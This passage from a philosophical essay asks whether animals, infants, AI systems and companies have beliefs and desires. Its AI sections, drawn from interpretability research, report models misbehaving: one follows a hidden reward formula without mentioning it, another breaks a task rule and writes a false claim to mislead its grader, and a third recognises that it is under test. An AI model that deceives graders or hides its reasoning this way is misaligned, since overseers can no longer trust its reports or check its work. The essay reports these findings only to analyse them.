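Children aged three to five tended to pick the partner, but children of two and a half did not. A grey parrot called Griffin later passed a version of the test that Irene Pepperberg and colleagues gave him, and Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues found that olive baboons could pass one too. (Griffin had learned to use English words for objects and colors, so he is not the best example of an animal without language. The baboons had no such training.)

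The four-cup test rules out mere avoidance of the empty cup, but it doesn't show that a baboon has the concepts "or" and "not". A baboon with a map of likelihoods would also choose the other cup in the pair, since finding one empty raises the chance of food in the other from a half to certainty. To do this, the baboon must represent the two cups as linked, so that news about one changes what it expects of the other, as step 2 requires. Baboons can pass a test that two-year-olds fail even though they already talk, but animals usually get many more trials to learn.

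### Chimpanzees that change their minds

A believer should be able to give up a conclusion when the evidence for it turns out to be bad. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda do this. Each chimpanzee got a clue about which box held food, chose a box, and then got another clue and could choose again.

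404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees. In the first two, the chimpanzees got a strong clue about which box held food, such as seeing the food, and a weak clue, such as hearing something rattle. They were more likely to switch boxes if the weak clue came first. In the third, the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over one they had seen was empty, so they hadn't just picked the best box and forgotten the rest. In the fourth, they were more likely to switch when a second clue told them something new than when the experimenter shook the same box again.

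The fifth experiment is the most important for the argument. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, describes the experiment, which tested 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee heard a box rattle and chose it. The experimenter then took either a stone or a leaf out of the box. A stone could have made the noise, so the noise was no longer a reason to expect food, whereas a leaf could not have made it. In another version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. In both versions, the chimpanzees were much more likely to switch boxes when the first clue turned out to be worthless.

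#### What the chimpanzees were thinking about

Engelmann thinks it is very hard to explain this without saying that the chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees that they reflect but doesn't know how an animal without language would represent something like "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box". He thinks the chimpanzees may mostly use pictures.

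Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are more skeptical. They distinguish two ways new information can count against a belief. Suppose Amy tells you it is raining. If you look outside and see that it isn't, what you see *overrides* what she told you. If you learn instead that Amy is unreliable about the weather, this *undermines* her report without showing that it is false. Responding to undermining information seems to require thinking about one's evidence, since Amy's unreliability has nothing to do with the weather. Niederl and Virányi object that the chimpanzees got overriding information, because the new clue made the old one irrelevant rather than merely casting doubt on it.

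This is partly right, because if there is one piece of food and one box turns out to contain a stone, the food is probably in the other box. But if the chimpanzees had only been updating their view of what was in the box, the leaf should have had the same effect, since it isn't food either. They responded differently to the stone, which suggests that they connected it with the noise.

Even so, they could have made this connection without thinking about evidence. A chimpanzee might represent food in the box as the cause of the rattle, see the stone, and then represent the stone as the cause. These thoughts are all about boxes, stones and noises. Similarly, a mechanic who finds a loose exhaust pipe and stops suspecting the engine could go on to ask how good the evidence was, but doesn't have to. The chimpanzee's change of mind looks like inference, and more than a habit of going from rattles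 to food, but it isn't clearly reflection.

The conference abstract also describes a newer experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The chimpanzees could see whether the competitor had looked for evidence, even when they couldn't see the evidence. They changed their choice more often when the competitor had evidence and they had none than in the reverse case. If this result holds up, chimpanzees treat another's access to evidence as a reason to doubt their own choice, which is harder to explain by what they know about stones and noises. But the result barely reached statistical significance, and a simpler rule, such as following those who have looked, could also produce it.

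#### Learning whom to trust

The same difficulty affects studies of whether animals notice that someone is unreliable. In one, a person pointed dogs to food correctly, then sometimes pointed to an empty container, and then pointed correctly again. The dogs became less willing to follow this person's pointing but would still follow a new person's. They may have judged the first person unreliable, but they may also just have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem. If an animal learns that a source is bad by being let down repeatedly, simple learning from those experiences could explain its later behavior.

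Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried to avoid this by changing the signal. They tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both then switched to new signals, such as crouching or making a sound. A subject who thought "that person is unreliable" should distrust that person's new signal from the start.

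None of the three groups (dogs, pigs and two-year-olds) followed the reliable person more than the unreliable one. They did become less willing to follow people in later trials, which might reflect a general uncertainty. The failure to favor the reliable person counts against the idea that dogs and pigs readily judge who is reliable. But the two-year-olds did no better, and few people would conclude from this that two-year-olds have no beliefs.

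### Looking big and being big

Nelson uses another group of chimpanzee studies to answer an objection from within Sellars's philosophy. Sellars held that to know something by perception, a subject must be reliable and know that it is reliable. If having concepts requires knowledge of this sort, then a crow's success at matching cards can't show that it has concepts.

Many interpreters think Sellars's condition is too strict if it requires explicit thoughts about reliability, since most adults rarely have them. They think an implicit grasp of the difference between how things are and how they look is enough. Sellars imagined a necktie shop soon after the invention of electric lighting, where a blue tie looks green under the new lights. A customer learns to say that it "looks green" to avoid saying that it is green. O'Shea and deVries assume that this takes language, but Nelson thinks chimpanzees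 can do something similar.

Carla Krachun and colleagues tested this with grapes and lenses in 2016:

1. They checked that the chimpanzees preferred large grapes to small ones, and showed them what the lenses did.
2. They put a small grape behind a magnifying lens and a large one behind a shrinking lens, so that the small grape looked bigger. The chimpanzees had to choose between them.
3. They repeated this after moving the containers out of sight, so that the chimpanzees could not just keep track of where the large grape was.
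4. Finally, they put a large grape behind the magnifying lens and a medium one behind plain glass. A chimpanzee that had only learned to avoid the magnifying lens would now choose wrongly.

According to Nelson, every chimpanzee passed all the lens tests. Half passed a test in which a mirror changed the apparent number of items, and five out of seven passed one in which filters changed the items' apparent color.

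Niederl and Virányi suggest that the chimpanzees could have learned from a few disappointments to avoid the big-looking grape. The final test does not rule this out, even though the correct grape there looked bigger than the other one. The experimenters chose the other grape, a medium one, to look the same size as the small grape had looked through the magnifying lens. A chimpanzee that had learned to avoid grapes of that apparent size would still have chosen correctly.

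The associative explanation doesn't account as easily for the effect of the demonstration. In an earlier study, the researchers did not show the chimpanzees how the lenses worked, and only five out of fourteen passed. If the later group did better because it had seen how a lens changes the way a grape looks, this suggests that the chimpanzees used that information and did not just learn from their mistakes. They might still have understood it as a fact about lenses and not about their own eyesight. That understanding would meet the relaxed version of Sellars's condition, which requires only an implicit grasp of when not to trust how something looks, but it is no evidence that a chimpanzee could justify its choice.

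### Infants and people with aphasia

People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke, provide a different kind of evidence. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported on a man whose aphasia was so severe that he could not reliably understand or produce sentences. He could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs. In 2005 Varley and other colleagues studied three men who had trouble with sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. The men could still do arithmetic in which the order of the numbers or the position of brackets changes the answer.

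These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that people reason in sentences of their spoken language. They also count against Frey's claim that to believe something is to hold a sentence true, at least if holding a sentence true requires understanding it. A man who can no longer understand sentences about where his keys are may still look for them in the right drawer.

A lingualist can reply that these adults once had language and still had some words. Perhaps people need language to acquire beliefs and concepts but can keep them after losing it. This reply is fair, and it means that aphasia can't show that a crow has beliefs. But the lingualist is now making a claim about how thinkers develop rather than what thinking consists of, and evidence for that claim would have to come from creatures that have not yet learned a language.

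In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues tested whether infants aged 12 and 19 months could infer the identity of a hidden object. They showed the infants two different objects that looked the same from above. Both objects went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one of them out so that only its top showed. When the other object came into view, the infants had enough information to work out which one was in the cup. They tended to look longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. Their pupils also widened when they could have worked out the answer, which suggests some mental effort before the cup's contents were revealed.

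One-year-olds have heard a great deal of speech, and some know a few words, but they are unlikely to have learned "or" and "not" well enough to reason with them. Looking times show that something did not fit what the babies expected, but not how they arrived at the expectation. They might have eliminated one possibility or tracked both objects on something like a map. A lingualist who denies that the babies infer anything must explain why they expect the right object when they have seen only the other one.

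### What would show more than a Humean system

A Humean system, which passes from one representation to another without representing the link between them, could do most of this. The apes that choose the unseen cup and the baboons that pass the four-cup test need states that change together in the right way, but they don't need a thought of the form "if this cup is empty, the food is in that one". The same is true of the crows if Vonk is right about how they see the cards. If Nelson is right, the crows have second-order representations, but Nelson acknowledges that this leaves open whether those representations amount to logic.

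The chimpanzees are the best candidates for Aristotelian inference, which requires representing the link between two things and not just moving from one to the other. If a chimpanzee stops relying on a rattle as a sign of food when it sees a stone that could have made the noise, it treats the link between noise and food as something that can fail. This is more flexible than a fixed association, but the chimpanzee might only have a richer set of Humean transitions, in which a rattle leads it to expect food unless something else could have made the noise.

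One way to look for this would be to see whether a chimpanzee tests the link between a sign and what it indicates. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned to find food by shaking boxes, and is then given a new kind of box that might rattle even when empty. Before it chooses between two closed boxes, the experimenter lets it play with an open one that it can see is empty. Shaking the open box can't produce food, but it would show whether the new boxes rattle when empty. If chimpanzees shook it mainly when they were about to rely on sound, and ignored rattles on the next trial if it had rattled, that would be strong evidence that they were checking whether a rattle is a sign of food. The Acquisition Problem wouldn't arise, because they would never have chosen a rattling box of the new kind and found it empty.

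A chimpanzee that never did this could still satisfy step 2. The outcome would matter more to those who think a person must be able to examine its own reasons.

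## Whether AI systems have beliefs and desires that do not depend on language

AI systems are in one respect easier to study than chimpanzees. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a program, change one inner state and see what the program does next. Sellars imagined a machine of this kind in "Being and Being Known" (1960). His robot sends out radiation as it moves around, picks up what bounces back, and keeps a record on a tape, roughly as follows:

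1. When a certain pattern of radiation returns, the robot prints a "sentence" on the tape, such as one for lightning at a particular place and time.
2. It scans the tape and prints further sentences that follow from those already there. It can also generalize. If entries for thunder keep following entries for lightning, it prints a sentence to the effect that thunder follows lightning.
3. Some of its sentences concern what it will do, and printing one of these leads it to act.

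As the robot explores, its tape becomes a fuller and more accurate picture of its surroundings. According to *A Summary Of "Being And Being Known" by Wilfred Sellars* (2023), Sellars wanted to keep the old idea that a knower shares a structure with what it knows, but he disputed the version that followers of Thomas Aquinas used to support their belief that the intellect is immaterial. He used the robot as an example because its tape shares a structure with the world even though the robot is entirely material.

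Sellars thought that a mark on the robot's tape means lightning only if it both pictures lightning and plays roughly the role in the robot that the word "lightning" plays in English. In *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, Sachs connects this distinction between picturing and meaning with Norbert Wiener's work on feedback, in which a machine's actions change the signals it receives, and these signals change what it does next.

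Engineers wired Sellars's robot to print sentences, but most inner states of today's AI systems form during training without anyone writing them. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so only the systems that learn from games or video and never encounter human language could show that beliefs can arise without it.

### A network that plans its moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no separate part for predicting how the board would change. The researchers wanted to know whether it planned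 anyway, and looked for plans in its inner activity:

1. For each square, they defined two facts about the rest of the game. One was whether the player would step onto the square again, and from which side. The other was whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction.
2. They ran the network for 3,000 games and recorded its inner activity and what it went on to do.
3. They trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to guess these facts from the activity. A probe for one square had only 160 adjustable numbers.
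4. They tested the probes on 1,000 new games.

The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute a sensible route from the board alone, and its success would then be no evidence about the network.

When the decoded moves are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. Several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one game, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, its plans improved during the wait.

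The researchers then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. At squares on the short route, they added the activity pattern that the probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random patterns of similar strength. They tested 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box did. The table gives the success rate for changes to each of the network's three layers.

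| Layer changed | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In many cases, random patterns worked about a third of the time, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can stop the network from taking it. The result for boxes in the third layer is therefore the clearest, because random patterns almost never worked there.

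### Whether the network meets Sellars's conditions

The network has something like a map, because its inner activity is laid out like the board, with a place for each square. Its designers built in that layout but not the arrows, which represent what will happen on each square later in the game. The map therefore covers time as well as space, as Koons and Sachs think an animal's map must.

The map also guides action. An arrow is in one way a prediction about the network's own behavior, but changing the arrows also changes where the network goes. This makes them more like a bus driver's intention to turn left than a passenger's belief that the bus will turn left.

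It is harder to say whether one state leads to another by inference. When the network works backward from a target, it marks the last push that would get a box there, then the push before that, and so on around the walls. This resembles the reasoning of someone who wants to be at the airport by noon and works out when to leave home. Bush and colleagues also show that the network adjusts its plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including some where walls appear and disappear, which a fixed habit of pushing boxes certain ways would not do. Their evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. The bad route may fade only because nothing connects with it. Even so, the layout of the board supports the states that remain, and this is most of what an inference-supporting representation requires.

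Training can set a standard for the network, as natural selection does for bees, because it strengthens connections that have led to solved levels. A plan that traps a box in a corner fails by that standard, even though the network isn't following a rule. Davidson might object that the standard belongs to the designers, as in his example of the heat-seeking missile. The designers did choose what to reward, but nobody designed the network to search from both ends at once, and researchers discovered that it does so by studying its inner activity.

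The network doesn't seem to represent its own rules of inference. Its plans all reflect the fact that the player can't pull a box, but the probes tested for planned moves, not rules, and the results can be explained without a state that represents this fact. In Sellars's terms, the network is probably a Humean system. His robot, which prints that thunder follows lightning, is closer to an Aristotelian one.

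The most important thing the Sokoban network lacks is a separate desire. A rabbit can use the same landmark to find shelter or berries, depending on what it needs, but the network uses its map only to get boxes onto targets. Because it never has to choose between that goal and another, its "desire" to move the boxes there may just be the way the whole network works.

#### World models

A world model is a part of an AI system that predicts what will happen, often after a possible action. The game-playing system MuZero uses one to try out sequences of moves before choosing. An explicit world model isn't always an advantage, since the kind of network that Bush and colleagues studied plays Sokoban better than MuZero does. Other world models learn from video, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, which learned first from internet videos and then from recordings of robot arms. To have an arm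 move a cup, a person supplies a picture of the cup in the right place. The system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses those that should bring the scene closest to the picture.

Given a different picture, this system behaves differently on the basis of the same predictions, so it separates how things are from what to bring about more clearly than the Sokoban network does. But a person supplies the picture, and engineers wrote the procedure that compares it with the predictions. Without a picture, the system has no goal. It seems to have a good substitute for beliefs but no desires of its own.

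### Reading attitudes from a network

The Sokoban researchers had to decide in advance what to look for. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious project called thought logging, in which a program would examine a network and list its attitudes as they change. The log for a chess system might record that the system has the goal of winning, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and that it now has the goal of making that move.

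A log like this would have to record whole propositions, not just concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a network, the network might represent killing humans as something to do or as something to avoid. The log would also have to distinguish attitudes. A network that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, or it might be trying to cause one.

To find out what a state represents, researchers need some idea of what gives it its content. Chalmers explains that, on many theories, a state's content depends on information, use, or both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to be active when cats are around. Its use is what it makes the system do, such as look for cats. Probes mainly provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. The case that the Sokoban network has plans is fairly strong because it includes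 both kinds of evidence.

Several methods get part of the way to a thought log:

- **Editing a fact.** Researchers found a layer of a language model that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model produced "Rome". The model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This looks like the wide inferential connection that Stich expects of beliefs. But when a prompt began with Rome and asked for its tower, the model did not give the Eiffel Tower.
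- **Probing for a proposition.** Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which squares it represented as black or white. When they changed a black square to white in its inner activity, it made moves that suited the altered board.
- **Combining probes.** Given a short text about some people, one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Together they can read off that Greg lives in Italy.
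- **Sorting activity into features.** Researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Most seem to stand for concepts, not propositions. A feature for sycophancy may not even stand for a concept, since one can flatter people without thinking about flattery.
- **Reading a model's written reasoning.** This already consists of sentences, but it often misreports why the model gave an answer.

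None of these methods was a reliable way of telling goals from beliefs, and desires are half of what the attitude criterion requires.

Chalmers considers the objection that AI systems can't have attitudes because they have no minds. He replies that researchers can study *generalized* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is a sensible approach to the research, but it doesn't support the attitude criterion. If even a thermostat has generalized attitudes, having them can't be enough for moral status.

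Another objection is that we could predict everything a network does from its calculations, without mentioning attitudes. Chalmers answers that we wouldn't learn from the calculations why it acted, and that we would miss patterns that many different systems share. The same is true of animals. We might predict a crow's flight to the stone from a complete description of its nerve cells without learning that it was looking for a nut.

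A more serious difficulty is that the content of a state may depend on what is outside the system. Suppose engineers connect the Sokoban network to a machine that moves real crates in a warehouse. The same inner activity might then be about crates rather than symbols in a game. If so, nobody could read the network's attitudes from its inner activity alone. Chalmers suggests that researchers could also consider facts about the environment, or settle for the part of the content that the system's internals determine.

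### Translating inner activity into words

In 2026 researchers began to get descriptions of a language model's states without choosing the propositions first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one point, and writes a short description of it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

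This procedure does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers tested some of them by editing. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although descriptions of its inner activity did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, had the second copy turn the edited text into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's activity at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

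This is good evidence of a state that works like a belief, because the edit concerned what would happen if the model gave an even number, and the model's choice changed accordingly. In a similar experiment, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of the rhyme that the model seemed to be planning. The rhyme changed about half the time, but this is weaker evidence, because the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely.

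The descriptions are often wrong, and may, for instance, name a king whom the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a smaller and older model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the first copy started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, the pair accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a pair that started normally, but 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. One possible reason the pair scored nearly as well is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of what the second copy needs. Even in the normal pair, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during the last stage of training. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were better, but only 64 percent of their claims about themes and 24 percent of their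 claims about details were plausible.

A description alone is therefore poor evidence of what a model believes. Editing the description gives better evidence, because an edit would be unlikely to change the model's behavior in the right direction if the description were unrelated to the model's state.

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identified inner representations that Claude can report, control and use in reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and deliberate with. Stich's second mark of belief was that normal adults can become aware of their beliefs and report them, so these representations would be better candidates for beliefs than ones that only affect the next word. The comparison to brain activity concerns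 access to information and does not show that the model feels anything.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. This proved difficult, and by the end of the year the team had turned to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's activity into text is one of the more successful approaches, but the resulting tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so much of what looks like inference in these models now happens outside the text.

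### Whether language models understand what they say

Brandom's parrot says "That's red" without treating this as ruling out "That's green". A language model usually gets such connections right and can explain them too. If having a concept means mastering inferences, language models seem to have many concepts. Ryan Simonelli similarly argues in "Sapience without Sentience" that training on text could in principle be enough to master the inferential role of any word, so a language model could understand what it says without feeling anything. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) also use Brandom's theory to interpret language models in *Do Large Language Models Defend Inferentialist Semantics?*.

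One possible objection is that inferences between sentences aren't enough, because on Sellars's account a word's role also includes moves from perception into language and from language into action. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) distinguishes inferential meaning from referential meaning, which connects words with things. A model that has only processed text might have the first without the second. The objection is weaker now that many models can take in images and operate software, which gives them some moves from perception into language and from language into action.

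A different objection is that language models only simulate assertion. When a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, she commits herself to that claim. The customer can ask for her reasons, and she has to answer for it if she is wrong. If a language model produces the same sentence, people may blame the company that made it, but it is unclear whether the model has committed itself to anything. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that understanding depends on normative statuses, such as being committed to a claim, which current models lack however sophisticated their behavior is. It discusses a proposal to call their output "degenerate speech acts".

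There are also positions in between. According to the blog post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale thinks language models belong to the practice of giving reasons in some way without fully taking part. This seems a fair description of a model that defends a claim, gives it up when someone points out a mistake, and then makes the same claim in its next conversation. A model with a lasting memory could keep track of its claims, but people would still have to decide whether to hold it to them and what that would involve.

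The objection is about assertion, though, and belief may require less. A spy can assert what she doesn't believe, and a dog may believe that its ball is behind a door without ever asserting anything. If language models make no real assertions, their sentences are a poor guide to what they believe, but some of their inner states might still be beliefs.

### In the text or beneath it

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini located an AI character's beliefs in the sentences it stores in a file. But a stored sentence has no effect until the model reads it. When the text and the model's inner states conflict, we can ask which of them determines what the model does.

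Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such a conflict. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the model supported this. So the model's report followed an inner state with the content that the answer is 491, rather than a written statement that it is 492.

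In a model that works like this, the best candidates for beliefs are its internal states. A model that writes out its reasoning also often depends on the steps it has written, as people depend on notes in a long calculation. But the 491 case and the unmentioned reward show that written reasoning can leave out states that guide what the model does.

These states may not be tied to particular words. When researchers translated English descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity into French, the second copy could rebuild the activations almost as well as from the English. This result is only suggestive, since the second copy can read both languages and may treat the French as a translation of the English. Chalmers, by contrast, reports that editing facts in earlier models seemed to affect words more than concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately.

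Even if language models think in something other than words, they learned to do so largely from human writing. Lingualists could argue, as they do about people with aphasia, that thinkers may need language to acquire beliefs but not to keep them. Language models therefore can't show that lingualism is wrong about crows. The Sokoban network could show this, because it learned from boxes and walls, but its states are much less like a person's beliefs.

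#### Ward's conditions for personhood

Neither kind of system clearly qualifies as a person on Ward's account in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. Ward proposes that an AI person would need agency, self-awareness and a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and want. Agency is the condition closest to the attitude criterion. The Sokoban network may have a little agency, but its world contains no other minds, and nobody has shown that it represents itself as a thinker. Ward found the evidence about the language models of the time inconclusive.

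Suggestive later evidence comes from the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. In descriptions of its inner activity, this line appeared as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. If these descriptions were right, the model wanted a grader to believe something false, the kind of attitude Ashley's dog seemed to have when she scratched at the door. But the simpler explanation of the dog's behavior may apply here too. If statements like this had earned rewards earlier in training, the model could have learned to produce them without representing what a grader would believe.

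There is better evidence that models represent their own situation. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, a description of its activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often during tests than in ordinary use, and that making the tests more realistic made these mentions less frequent. This suggests that the model represents that it is being tested. Locke's kind of self-awareness would require more, such as the model thinking of itself as the same thinker at different times.

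### A represented goal or only a tendency

To show that a network has a goal, and not merely a tendency to behave in a certain way, researchers would have to find a state that represents an outcome and show that the network chooses its actions because they lead to that outcome. The Sokoban experiments provide part of this evidence. After the researchers changed the network's route, it still got every box onto a target, so it can reach the same result by different means. But the result was always the same, and the network may tend to produce it without representing it.

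A better test would use a version of the game in which the targets are red or blue, and a signal at the start of each level shows which color counts:

1. The researchers train a probe to read which color the network is pursuing, after the signal has disappeared.
2. In a new level, they change this state from red to blue and leave the network's map of boxes and walls alone. If the state represents a goal, the network should plan a route to the blue targets, and find another if a wall blocks the first.
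3. In another level, they leave the goal alone and change the map, so that the network represents a wall where there is none. It should now go around the missing wall and still head for the original color.

A network that did all this would, like the rabbit, combine a state that represents how things are with another that represents what to bring about. If the change in the second step only made the network push boxes to the left, because blue targets had usually been on the left in training, it would have a tendency to push left but would not represent a goal.

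The experiment with odd and even numbers resembles the third step. The researchers changed what Claude Opus 4.6 represented about the reward, and its behavior changed as if it were still pursuing reward. But they did not find a state that represents getting the reward as a goal, or change the model's goal while leaving its beliefs alone. Doing both in one model, across many unfamiliar tasks, would be strong evidence that it has something like both beliefs and desires. It would not show that the model is attracted to what it pursues, since the radio man, whose beliefs about radios guide where he goes, could also pass a test like this.

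## Cases the criterion gets wrong

The attitude criterion is false if any being, whether an animal, a machine or an organization, has beliefs and desires but doesn't matter for its own sake. Beings that matter without having beliefs or desires wouldn't refute it, but we would have to ask what else gives a being moral status, and whether we still need the criterion once we know.

### Thermostats and chess programs

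Dennett's potted ivy is easy to exclude. It bends toward the light because cells on the shaded side of the stem grow longer. Nothing in the plant both represents that the light is around the corner and could lead to anything besides growth.

A thermostat is a slightly harder case, because it has an inner state that varies with the temperature. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, including that the room is too cold and that the boiler is on. But he says it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if an engineer connected it to other equipment.

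Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, its states have more causes and effects, and it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating. Eventually we would say that it has beliefs about the particular room it heats. But Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" when a simple thermostat turns into something that really represents the world.

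*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to distinguish animals from thermostats, which it calls the unity condition. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this. If we say that the animal wants food, we pick out a pattern that a physiological description would miss. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so we learn nothing more by saying that it wants the room to be warmer.

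The condition gives a good reason to exclude the thermostat, but it might exclude newborns too. A newborn turns toward a touch on its cheek and sucks on whatever enters its mouth. If these are two separate reflexes, each with its own explanation, the baby doesn't yet want milk in the sense the condition requires.

A chess program meets the condition, at least within chess, because it can reach checkmate by countless routes. A defender of the criterion could try to exclude it by asking for richer inference, but each way of doing so has a cost:

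- We could require inferences about more than one subject. A chess program can't reason about anything but chess. But whatever a newborn thinks about, it probably isn't much.
- We could require that almost any belief can combine with almost any other, as Stich suggests. A rat might then fail, if what it knows about mazes never affects how it deals with other rats.
- We could require that a believer represent its own rules of inference, like Sellars's Aristotelian systems. This would exclude rats, babies and perhaps every animal except humans. But a programmer could write a chess program that stores rules as statements and reasons about them, so a program might qualify after all.

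The case of the game-playing program suggests that the criterion should not require richer inference, since machines can meet strict standards of reasoning more easily than babies can. The program seems to lack any concern about winning.

### A company with goals and policies

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies can have beliefs and desires. *Zombies Incorporated* explains his view that a company's decision-making procedures let it form pairs of beliefs and desires that lead it to act. For example, the board of a bakery chain might accept a report that rye bread sells well in the north and adopt the goal of selling more bread, so the company opens shops there. Later philosophers have argued that companies can also have counterparts of blame and regret. A company's attitudes depend on its members' use of language, but the criterion covers attitudes with or without language.

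A company can reach a conclusion that most of its directors reject, which is some reason to think that the company itself, and not only its directors, has beliefs and desires. Suppose a bakery's policy is to open a shop only if the rent is affordable and there are enough bakers in town. Anna, one of its three directors, thinks that both are true. Ben thinks the rent is affordable but there aren't enough bakers, and Carla thinks there are enough bakers but the rent is too high. If the board takes a majority vote on each question, it will conclude that both conditions hold and open the shop, though Ben and Carla think it shouldn't. But we can still explain the decision by citing the directors' beliefs and their wish to follow the procedure, so it remains disputed whether the company has attitudes of its own.

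*Zombies Incorporated* argues against the more ambitious accounts of companies as follows:

1. We owe an important kind of moral concern to anything that has the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being.
2. We don't owe companies that kind of concern.
3. So companies don't have that type of psychology.

According to the paper, companies don't matter morally because they have no experiences. We may have reasons to treat them in some ways as if they did, but those reasons come from our own interests.

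A defender of the attitude criterion could instead accept that companies have moral status. Kenneth Silver argues that anyone who thinks companies are genuine agents should also think they can deserve moral consideration, though he grants that it sounds absurd to say McDonald's has moral rights. Vaidya (2025), in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, agrees that companies have moral standing, but bases it on intelligence tied to preferences and not on sentience. This is close to the attitude criterion. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, think that organizations have no right to life or to vote, but that we can owe it to them to keep our promises or show gratitude.

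Suppose a bakery's founding aim was to last a hundred years, but after fifty years its owners, workers and customers would all be better off if it closed. No human interests would then favor keeping it open, and it is hard to think of any reason to do so for the bakery's own sake. But if a crow's neighbors would all be better off with the crow dead, there would still be a reason to keep it alive for its own sake.

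The company is a more serious counterexample than the chess program because it can reason about almost anything its members can. To exclude it, defenders of the criterion would again need to require something like the crow's eagerness for food.

### Newborns, cognitive disability and pain without belief

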